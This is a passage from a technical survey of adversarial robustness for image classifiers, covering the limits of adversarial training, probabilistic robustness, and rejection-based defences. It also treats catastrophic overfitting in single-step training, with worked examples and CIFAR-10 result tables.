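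Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that, under some conditions, the solutions of adversarial training approach a Bayes classifier as ε goes to zero, and that no other Bayes classifier has a smaller weighted perimeter. Suppose, for example, that the two classes are equally common at every point between −1 and 1, and that their combined density falls linearly from 0.3 at either end to 0.1 at 0. Every boundary in this range has the same ordinary error. But a small radius ε adds about 0.28ε to the error of a boundary at 0.9 and only about 0.1ε to that of a boundary at 0, so adversarial training puts the boundary where the density is lowest.

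The theorem requires a positive density of data everywhere, so it doesn't apply to a gap that contains no data. With the two points on the line, a boundary at 0.9 has a perimeter of 1 when ε is 0.5. When ε is 0.05, every boundary more than 0.05 from both points has a perimeter of zero, including this one. Adversarial training at a small radius keeps the boundary out of the small balls but doesn't otherwise constrain its position.

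Bungert and Stinson also need a "source condition", which roughly requires that the boundary can reach the least perimeter without moving by a distance comparable to ε. This is easy to satisfy with smooth densities and a smooth boundary, but one of their own illustrations violates it. In that example, the minus density is 3/16 to the left of −1, 2/16 from −1 to 1, and zero beyond. The plus density is zero, 2/16 and 5/16 on the same three stretches. Adversarial training avoids a boundary at −1 here, even though their formula gives it a limiting perimeter of 3/16, compared with 4/16 for a boundary between −1 and 1. At any small positive ε, a boundary at −1 adds 5ε/16 to the error, while one in the middle stretch and more than ε from its ends adds only 4ε/16. Shifting the boundary from −1 to −1 − ε lowers the perimeter to 3/16 but adds another 3ε/16 of ordinary error.

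### How far the boundary moves

If the densities tie only along a single surface, the Bayes classifier is unique, but adversarial training still moves the boundary a little. On a line, with the minus class on the left, the best boundary x* for adversarial training is where the minus density at x* − ε equals the plus density at x* + ε. Suppose the minus density near 0 is 0.2 − 0.1x and the plus density is 0.2 + 0.3x. Then the Bayes boundary is at 0, and x* is at −ε/2.

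Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound this displacement in any number of dimensions. In any bounded region, it is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners. Their examples show that neither order can be improved. An earlier bound by two of them was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.999 for d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, too large for the bound to be useful.

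In their proof, they assume that the trained plus region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region, and they remove a ball from the excess. Minus examples outnumber plus examples there by an amount proportional to D, so removing the ball lowers the error. It also creates new boundary, which adds a loss of order dε/r for a ball of radius r. Where the Bayes boundary has corners, the radius can only be about D/2, so removing the ball lowers the total loss once D exceeds a threshold of order √(dε). Where the boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed radius, and the threshold is of order dε. The trained classifier already has the lowest possible loss, so D can't exceed these thresholds.

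The exponent of ε no longer depends on the dimension d, but the constant does. For a smooth boundary, the constant is proportional to d. For images with d = 3,072 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, dε is about 96 at the benchmark radius of 8/255. Unless the remaining factors are very small, the bound is vacuous at that radius, and reducing ε to 1/255 improves it only by a factor of eight.

The version of the theorem for finite training sets needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. Even with C at 1.5 and the constants ignored, that number has about 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10's dimension and radius. This many examples are enough for the proof, but fewer may well be enough in practice. This version also assumes that both classes have positive density throughout the domain, so any input could belong to either. Bungert and Stinson had called this an "unreasonable constraint"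 for classification, since it means the classes are entirely mixed.

So the theorem is best read as a statement about how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust. Earlier proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict concerned restricted classifiers, such as linear ones. Morris and colleagues show that, for an unrestricted classifier and well-behaved densities, the drop in accuracy disappears as the radius shrinks.

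### Gradient descent on the adversarial loss

None of this shows that training finds the minimiser. For linear classifiers, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that it does. They study logistic regression with a score w·x and an ℓ∞ ball of radius c. Since the worst change costs c times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, the adversarial loss has an exact formula:

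Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + c‖w‖₁))

If some linear classifier separates the whole balls, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, which is the unit vector w that maximizes the lowest worst-case score. An earlier proof required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

One of their datasets has two examples, both labeled positive, at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with c = 1/4. Standard training would converge to the direction (2, 1). An attacker with radius 1/4 can reduce the first example's second coordinate to zero, and adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which ignores that coordinate. The smallest ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.417 for the standard direction and 0.5, the largest possible, for the adversarially trained one. Both are well above the training radius.

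Convergence is again very slow. On this dataset, the distance to the limiting direction after t steps shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. As with the two-neuron network, this hardly matters at small radii, because the margin is already about 0.46 at a distance of 0.19. Another result of Feng and Paudice is more worrying. For any radius and any number of steps, they construct a dataset that a robust linear classifier separates but on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed constant after that many steps. They don't prove a corresponding convergence result for networks.

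### Forgiving a share of the ball

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, think that full coverage demands too much. A few rare points in the ball, they argue, account for most of the accuracy that adversarial training gives up. Their alternative draws a change δ at random from the ball, usually uniformly, and counts an example as an error only if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ

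where h(x + δ) is the predicted class and ρ is a tolerance such as 1%.

On the line, this weakens the requirement only slightly. With ε = 0.5, the ball around the example at 1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5. A tolerance of 10% lets the boundary come as close as 0.6 instead of 0.5, so its distance from the example must still be at least 80% of the radius.

In high dimensions, the same tolerance allows the boundary to pass very close to the centre of the ball. In a 3,072-dimensional Euclidean ball, a flat boundary at a tenth of the radius from the centre cuts off only about 1.4 points in 100 million. Most of the ball's volume is near the surface, but a random point's displacement from the centre along any one direction is usually small. Its standard deviation is about 1/√d of the radius in d dimensions, or 0.018 here, which puts the boundary about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre. With 100 random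 points around each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the chance that any of them lands beyond such a boundary is about 7%.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a general upper bound on this share. If the boundary is at distance s from the centre and the ball has radius r, the share is at most

½ · (1 − s²/r²)^(d/2)

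which here gives 10 in 100 million. It shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

For the ℓ∞ ball the effect is stronger if every pixel value has equal weight in the score. Random pixel changes then mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the resulting change in the score is 1/96 of the largest possible change. A flat boundary at a tenth of the radius cuts off less than one part in 10^21 of the ball.

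These standard deviations also show how close a flat boundary can get before the probabilistic loss counts an error. The last column uses the benchmark radius of 8/255 and equal weights.

| Tolerance ρ | On a line | Euclidean ball, d = 3,072 | ℓ∞ ball, d = 3,072 | ℓ∞ distance at radius 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% of the radius | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.11/255 |
| 1% | 98% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 0.19/255 |
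| 1 in a million | almost 100% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.40/255 |

So for flat boundaries, probabilistic robustness at 8/255 amounts to ordinary robustness at a fraction of 1/255. Lowering the tolerance from one in ten to one in a million raises that equivalent radius by less than a factor of four.

A theorem of Robey and colleagues supports the same point in a different setting, where the data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class, and the ball is Euclidean. The best linear classifier under the probabilistic loss is also the best under the adversarial loss at a smaller radius, which is the distance from the centre at which a flat cut removes a share ρ of the ball. For a tolerance of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, this radius is 4.2% of ε. They also prove that the extra error compared with the Bayes classifier shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not shrink with no tolerance.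 The effective radius shrinks like 1/√d too, so the extra error disappears because the protection does, although they present the result as an escape from the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

### Networks that withstand noise and fail under attack

Real networks behave much as the calculation suggests. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a convolutional network on each, and looked for the smallest gradient-based change that caused an error. In the median problem, they found one for 90% of the test images. Around each of those images, they drew 2,000 random changes from a Euclidean ball whose radius was a multiple of the successful attack's length. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 0.17% of the images at twice the length, 2.6% at five times, and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet had an adversarial example for 94% of the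 images, but random changes ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of those.

If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws of noise ten times as long as the attack should find an error for about one image in 36,000, far below the observed 41%. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest errors. On CIFAR-10, a modest overestimate would be enough, since a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed figure if the nearest errors were at a little over 60% of the distance found. Random noise is therefore a reasonable test for errors at a fiftieth of the noise radius, but a poor one for errors at a tenth.

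Sutton and colleagues found that adding even large random noise during training did little to protect against attacks and lowered accuracy considerably.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proved that, for data spread evenly over a sphere, a classifier that is rarely wrong can still have errors near almost every example. Suppose the sphere has radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and the classifier is wrong on 1% of it. The errors are furthest from other points when they form a single cap. The edge of that cap is only about 0.042 from the equator, so half of the sphere lies within about 0.042 of an error, and 99% lies within about 0.084. Any other arrangement of the errors is at least as bad. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the first distance, to 0.086. Images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these figures do not carry over to CIFAR-10, but they show that a low error rate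 alone does not imply that errors are far away.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) raised a sampling problem that applies even to losses that cover the whole ball. Training can only cover the balls around training examples, and in high dimensions these fill a tiny part of the space around the data. Two Euclidean balls of equal radius in 3,072 dimensions, with centres a fifth of the radius apart, share only about 3 parts in 100 million of their volume. So even a model that fits every training ball perfectly must still generalise to nearly all of a test example's ball.

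### A wrong answer with no loss

The distances in the table assume a flat boundary, and a curved one can come closer. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows a classifier with a thin spike of the wrong class that contains a training example. If the spike fills less than the tolerated share of the ball, the probabilistic loss is zero, even though the model misclassifies the training example itself.

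Their repair counts an example as an error if the model misclassifies either the example itself or more than a share ρ of the ball. The loss then becomes ordinary error plus a probabilistic perimeter, much like the split for adversarial training. However, this protects only the centre of the ball, so a spike that stops just short of the example still adds nothing to the loss.

Bungert and colleagues prove that as the tolerance goes to zero, the lowest achievable error approaches that of adversarial training, if the penalty rises gradually with the share of errors instead of jumping at ρ. But a classifier that achieves this limit may not have the lowest adversarial error. In their counterexample, two minus examples carry weights of 2/5 and 1/5, and a plus example carries 2/5. The lighter minus example lies inside the heavier one's ball, and its own ball overlaps that of the plus example. The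 lowest adversarial error is 1/5, reached by misclassifying the lighter example. A classifier that answers plus throughout the plus example's ball, and at the single point where the lighter example lies, also has a limiting probabilistic error of 1/5, because random draws around the heavier example never hit that point. Its adversarial error is 3/5, because an attacker can move the heavier example there. Drawing half of the changes from the data themselves removes the problem, since those draws do hit the point.

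In practice the repair changed little. Bungert and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with both versions of the loss, then made 100 randomly altered copies of each misclassified image. For most of these images, all 100 copies were also misclassified. But both versions left some images for which most of the copies were classified correctly, and the repaired loss did not clearly produce fewer of them. They attribute this to training with only 20 draws at a time, of which one per cent is a fifth of a draw.

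### When a share is the right thing to measure

The case for probabilistic robustness is strongest when nobody chooses the perturbation. If the perturbation is random, the share of the ball on which a model fails is its probability of failure, and a spike that fills a billionth of the ball is harmless. Robey and colleagues compare their approach to control theory, where engineers often require a system to work with high probability instead of in every case. They also construct learning problems in which the probabilistic version needs far fewer examples than the adversarial one. Their training method uses random draws instead of an attack, so it takes less compute. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues again for predictors that are robust "to most rather than to all perturbations".

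The table shows what this achieves on CIFAR-10, with all figures for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images for which at least 99 of 100 random changes left the answer correct.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | At least 99% of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic, Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
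| Probabilistic, repeated by Bungert and colleagues, ρ = 1% | 81.73% | 0.24% | 69.96% |
| Probabilistic, repeated by Bungert and colleagues, ρ = 50% | 90.74% | 1.99% | 81.57% |

In the original experiments, the probabilistic method beat adversarial training by six points on the noise test and nine on unaltered images. Its lead on noise comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network was more stable, passing the noise test on about 98% of the images it classified correctly without noise, compared with about 94% for the probabilistic one.

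The repetition gives reason for caution even about the six points. Bungert and colleagues built on the original code and settings and averaged three runs. The original method's accuracy on noise never exceeded 81.57% at any of four tolerances, slightly below the figure originally reported for adversarial training. A stricter tolerance also did not reliably help against attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0.24% at a tolerance of 1%, 7.20% at 30% and 1.99% at 50%.

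The accuracy argument has also weakened since 2022. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is about as accurate on unaltered images as the probabilistic method, and it withstands attack at 8/255 on most of them. The networks and training budgets differ, so the comparison is not direct, but it shows that high accuracy on this dataset no longer requires giving up worst-case robustness.

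## Losses that accept rejection in place of a correct answer

The probabilistic loss overlooks wrong answers that fill only a small share of the ball. Rejection relaxes the requirement differently: no point in the ball may get a wrong answer, but declining to answer is as good as being right. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the usual definition. A model f is robust with rejection at radius ε on an example x with label y if

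f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ within ε of x

The first condition rules out a model that rejects everything. Nothing in the definition limits how close to x the rejections may begin.

Such a model often consists of an underlying classifier, which predicts a class for every input, and a rule for withholding some of its predictions. The model from the two-point example that rejects everything between −0.95 and 0.95 is robust with rejection at radius 0.5 on both points, whether its underlying classifier has a boundary at 0 or at 0.94. If the boundary is at 0.94, a shift of 0.07 takes the plus example to a point that the underlying classifier gets wrong, but the loss is still zero because the model rejects that point. Without rejection, the plus example has an input margin of 0.06.

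### A classifier at half the radius

Tramèr proves that a model with this kind of robustness can nevertheless be turned into an ordinary robust classifier. The new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

1. If the original model accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

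Suppose the original model is robust with rejection at ε on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the model accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies in the ball of radius ε around x. If it rejects x̂, the search has something to find, because the model accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

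d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also in the ball of radius ε around x, where every accepted point has the label y. The new classifier is therefore correct everywhere within ε/2 of x. Its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the original model's robust error with rejection at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

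The model on the line is robust with rejection even at radius 1.94, because the ball around 1 then stops at −0.94, just short of the inputs the model accepts and labels minus. The new classifier is therefore correct within 0.97 of both points, and the most any classifier could achieve is 1. Given an input at 0.1, the new classifier searches from −0.87 to 1.07 and finds only accepted inputs labeled plus, so it labels the input plus, whereas the underlying classifier, with its boundary at 0.94, labels it minus.

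The guarantee thus belongs to the constructed classifier and not to the deployed network with its rejection switched off. Robustness with rejection at 8/255 does not show that the network itself classifies correctly at 4/255, or at any smaller radius. And the constructed classifier is usually impractical, since for a neural network the search is an intractable optimisation problem. (A partial search can't return a wrong label if the original model really is robust with rejection at ε. It can only come back empty.)

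The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for radius ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. If the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x, then everything within ε/2 of x̂ has the same class as x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, so that class is correct. The detector also rejects unaltered examples within ε/2 of the decision boundary. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector built from it this way for radius 16/255 would reject every test image that the network classifies correctly.

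*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical detector with the same problem. It rejects inputs whose output margin is small compared with an estimate of how fast the scores can change, so it is useful only if most unaltered inputs are not near the decision boundary. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at the benchmark ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training reduced that to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of successful attacks.

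### Using the reduction to doubt large claims

Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A claim about a detector at ε is easier to judge when translated into a claim about a classifier at ε/2, because robust classification has established baselines and detection has few. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy with rejection for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, and none of their papers mentioned this implication.

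The claims could still be true, because the implied classifier needs an enormous amount of computation for each prediction, and perhaps that much computation could make it robust. Tramèr thinks this unlikely. The construction needs no additional training data, and data seems to be the bottleneck, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. A more mundane explanation for the claims is that most of the 14 papers tested only attacks that ignored the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

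Classifiers have improved since, but the best still fall short of what the strongest detection claims imply. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 81% at 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. The top model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at 8/255, a smaller radius.

Weak attacks can't inflate certified results, which fit the factor of two closely. The certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the certified detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those radii, the figures are 33% and 32%.

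### Training for low confidence

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) built rejection into the training loss. CCAT rejects an input if the network's confidence (its highest class probability) is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would classify correctly.

Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their normal labels. For the other half, an attack searches the ball for the change δ that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. The training target at that point is a mixture:

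λ · (the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 100% at the example, 41% at a tenth of the radius, and 10.1% at half the radius, where every other class gets 9.99%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the correct class's target at 100% throughout the ball.

The idea is that a network can sensibly extend low confidence to regions it never saw in training, which is hard to do with high confidence. Low confidence also avoids a conflict between neighbouring examples with different labels. If two such examples are exactly ε apart, each lies in the other's ε-ball, and Stutz and colleagues prove that the best classifier under adversarial training misclassifies the rarer one. CCAT can classify both correctly because λ is zero at distance ε.

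On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, or 7.65/255, and compared it with adversarial training on batches that were also half clean and half adversarial. Both models could reject inputs on which their confidence was low. Against ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, which neither was trained on, CCAT's robust error was 52.2% and the other model's was 98.4%. CCAT also had a lower error on unaltered images, 6.7% against 15.5%. At the training radius, its robust error was slightly higher, 68.4% against 62.7%.

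In the original tests of CCAT on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the best single attack run produced a robust error of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image over all 84 runs gave 39.1%. Individual runs evidently missed many errors, as happens with gradient masking. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, then attacked CCAT again, targeting each wrong class separately and trying several step sizes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy with rejection fell from 43.7% under the original kind of attack to 27.7% under the new one. At 16/255, it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. An adversarially trained network with no rejection option had 47.6% at 8/255 and 10.8% at 16/255.

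CCAT did better on MNIST. At a radius of 0.4, its robust accuracy was 75.5%, while the networks trained adversarially at 0.3 had none, even with confidence-based rejection. CCAT also rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits. But Chen and colleagues found that changes of at most 0.02 could make it reject 99.3% of the test digits.

This roughly matches the training targets. Stutz and colleagues report a rejection threshold of about 0.6 on SVHN. With ten classes, the target for the correct class drops below 0.6 at 5.7% of the training radius. For MNIST, where that radius is 0.3, this is a perturbation of 0.017.

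### A cost that falls with distance

Free rejection ignores the harm that a rejection can do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to step in. Their remedy, stratified rejection, attaches a cost between 0 and 1 to each rejection, and the cost never rises as the change gets larger. They use two kinds of cost for a rejection at distance r from the example:

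- The step cost is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 beyond that, for some fraction α₀.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls smoothly from 1 at the example to 0 at the edge of the ball.

An example's loss is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer anywhere in the ball. Otherwise, it is the penalty for the nearest rejection, if there is one. The total robust loss is the average over all examples.

At ε = 0.5 and t = 1, the model that rejects everything between −0.95 and 0.95 has a total robust loss of 0.9, because it starts rejecting about 0.05 from each point. A model that rejects only between −0.6 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.2. If rejection is not penalized, both models have a loss of zero.

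The step cost also restores a constraint on the underlying classifier. An example with zero loss has no errors or rejections within α₀ε, so the underlying classifier is correct throughout that smaller ball. This is ordinary robustness at radius α₀ε, and it still holds when rejection is turned off.

### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

Chen and colleagues' own method, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), does not change the training loss. It adds a check at prediction time to a network trained with adversarial training or TRADES. The check runs PGD from the input to search for a different prediction within a small consistency radius c, and CPR rejects the input if the search finds one. This is Tramèr's reverse construction with an approximate search and a c much smaller than ε/2. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set c to 0.0055 (1.4/255) so that CPR would reject about 5% of correctly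 classified validation images. The check takes ten PGD steps per prediction.

If the search were perfect, CPR's robustness would follow from that of the base network. Suppose CPR accepts a wrong answer at some point within ε of an example. The base network then assigns the same wrong class to everything within c of that point, so it is wrong somewhere within ε − c of the example. A rejection at distance r implies that the base network makes an error within r + c. So if the base network is correct within ε − c, CPR gives no wrong answers within ε and rejects nothing closer than ε − 2c. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a base network that is correct within 6.6/255 ensures that CPR gives no wrong answers within 8/255 and answers correctly up to 5.2/255.

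The table gives Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The loss columns show total robust loss (lower is better), with the step penalty applied to rejections within the stated distance.

| Model | Unaltered images rejected | Loss at 8/255, free rejection | Loss at 8/255, cost up to 0.4/255 | Loss at 16/255, cost up to 0.8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.00% | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
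| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.59% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 9.12% | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 9.57% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.57% | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

Under every cost in the main comparison, CPR's loss on CIFAR-10 was lower than the best competitor's, by at least 12.8% in relative terms at 8/255 and at least 7.3% at 16/255. The 7.3% reduction is from 0.849 to 0.787.

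CCAT's loss of 1.000 means that for every test image, the attacks found either an error within 8/255 or a rejection within 0.4/255. With TRADES and CPR, the attacks found neither an error within 8/255 nor a rejection within 1.6/255 for 57.1% of images. But if every rejection within 8/255 counts as an error, CPR is slightly worse than its base network, with at most 45.9% of images free of errors, against 48.7% for TRADES alone.

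Much of CPR's gain probably comes from the shift in radius. The adversarially trained base network has 84.84% accuracy on unaltered images and 47.6% at 8/255. Linear interpolation gives about 54% at 6.6/255, close to CPR's 56.7% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The shift has its largest effect on MNIST, where c is 0.1. An attack of radius 0.4 defeats the base network completely, but CPR only needs that network to be correct within 0.3, the radius it was trained for, and has 90.4% robust accuracy with rejection at 0.4.

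In practice, CPR searches only with PGD, so it depends on the base network having usable gradients. If the network's gradients were masked, even an input right beside the boundary would pass the check. Chen and colleagues therefore attacked the check as well, looking for inputs where the network gives the same wrong answer before and after the PGD steps. This lowered the adversarially trained version's score from 60.7% under AutoAttack to 57.4%, and combining all their attacks gave the 56.7%.

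### Rejection under newer attacks

Adversarial training alone does not make confidence a good guide to which answers to reject. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested three strong variants on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The networks classified between 50% and 55% of the attacked images correctly. But to keep errors to 5% of the accepted answers, they could accept only 18% to 26% of the images. AutoAttack is designed only to change the prediction, so an attack that also targeted the rejection rule could lower these shares further.

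*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests prediction stability, an idea close to CPR's, as a way to detect attacks on 14 networks. Each detection score is judged by the chance that it ranks a random unaltered image above a random attacked one, so 0.5 is guessing. Against PGD at 8/255, confidence scored 0.023, because the attack made the networks extremely confident in the wrong class. Stability scored 0.73 at the same radius and 0.83 at 2/255. When the attack also tried to keep the prediction stable, detection collapsed, but the attack changed far fewer predictions. It could rarely both change a prediction and keep it stable. However, this was only one attack objective, and CCAT had also looked much stronger before Chen and colleagues changed their attack objective.

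## Training experiments that check only selected points in the ball

The probabilistic and rejection losses cover the whole ball but do not require every point in it to be classified correctly. Single-step adversarial training tolerates no errors, but it takes little compute because it calculates the loss at only one altered copy of each example, the FGSM point.

The FGSM point lies at the far end of a straight path from the example. Checking it alone is enough if the loss is linear across the ball, but training on FGSM points doesn't keep the loss linear. An FGSM step from 1 to 0.5 misses the error in the classifier that is correct at both points but wrong from 0.7 to 0.8.

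Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training by starting each step from a random point in the ball. They also described a failure of this method, which they called catastrophic overfitting, where a reasonably robust network can quickly drop to 0% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, so someone who monitors only the training attack won't notice the failure.

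The random start brings the checked point only slightly closer to the example. In the usual version, each pixel starts at a random offset between −ε and ε, then moves by 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss, stopping at the edge of the ball if it gets that far. About five pixels in eight end up at the edge, and the rest are at least a quarter of the way out.

### Right at both ends, wrong in between

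Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to errors that the step jumps over. They measure these with a quantity called distortion. Let s be the sign of the loss gradient at x, and define two sets of examples:

S_N: f(x) = y and f(x + ε·s) = y

S_D: f(x + k·ε·s) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1

distortion = |S_D ∩ S_N| / |S_N|

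Distortion is the share of examples that the network misclassifies somewhere along the FGSM step, among those it classifies correctly at both ends. Kim and colleagues estimate it by testing 100 points along each step. Distortion does not measure errors in other directions.

They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with three random seeds. In the run they plot, PGD accuracy on the training batches collapsed at epoch 22, and distortion appeared in the same epoch. Around epoch 45 the distortion disappeared and the robustness came back. At about epoch 72 the distortion returned and the robustness was lost again, for the rest of training.

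Kim and colleagues also recorded the last collapse batch by batch. After about 240 batches of epoch 71, PGD accuracy began to fall quickly while FGSM accuracy rose. The changes PGD found became smaller on average, so the attack was stopping short of the edge of the ball. The squared length of the loss gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. Plots around a single photograph of a dog show how the boundary changed. Just after the network had trained on the FGSM point, a short misclassified stretch appeared between the photograph and that point, and further training widened it.

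The table gives accuracy on the test images at the end of training. The published paper and the preprint have the same figures.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-step, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Single-step with three checks | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
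| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The collapsed network is more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. The extra correct answers come from images it normally gets wrong, since its accuracy was only 84.4% when Kim and colleagues attacked just the images it had classified correctly. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the altered pixels can contain information about that label, which the network has apparently learned to use. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger.

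Testing with perturbations made on another network barely reveals the problem. The collapsed network correctly classified 80.8% of images perturbed this way, compared with 83.8% for the network trained with seven-step PGD.

### Checking points along the step

Kim and colleagues' fix still computes a single gradient but tests several points along the step. With three checks, the points are a third of the way along, two thirds of the way along and at the far end. Training uses the first point that the network misclassifies, counting from the starting point itself, or the far end if the network gets them all right. The checks need no gradients, so they add less than an hour to the training time.

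With this change, the network did not collapse in 200 epochs, and distortion stayed at zero. PGD accuracy approached 100% on the training images but was only 33.9% on the test images. That gap is a slower kind of overfitting, which also affects multi-step training and lowers every robust accuracy in the table. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports about 50% PGD accuracy from ten-step training with a similar network and a 30-epoch schedule.

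Early in training the network misclassifies almost everything, so the repair mostly uses points close to the examples. The average change grows as the network improves, much as it would under a schedule that gradually raises ε. Kim and colleagues tested whether such a schedule would be enough by measuring the repair's average change in each epoch and using it as the ε for ordinary single-step training. That run still collapsed. A schedule shortens the step equally for every image, including those with no error along the way, and can still jump over an error close to another image. The test rules out the average size of the change as the explanation for the repair's success, but it doesn't separate the benefit of a suitable distance for each image from the benefit of training on actual errors, because the repair provides both.

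How much the checks add depends on the baseline. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty fast methods under identical training settings. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists the resulting AutoAttack scores for CIFAR-10: 38.33% for the method of Kim and colleagues, 37.28% for plain FGSM training, 44.33% for PGD training, and about 50% for the best of the published single-step methods. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, so a collapse late in training does not lower a method's score, and the scores are not comparable with end-of-training figures. They suggest that the checks add only about one percentage point to FGSM training that is stopped before it collapses.

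### Is the unchecked stretch the cause?

Training only at the corners of the ball does not by itself make robustness collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on PGD points after pushing every pixel to exactly +ε or −ε, which moved every training point to a corner. The network's accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. The FGSM points were all corners too, but PGD took several steps to find a corner where the loss was high.

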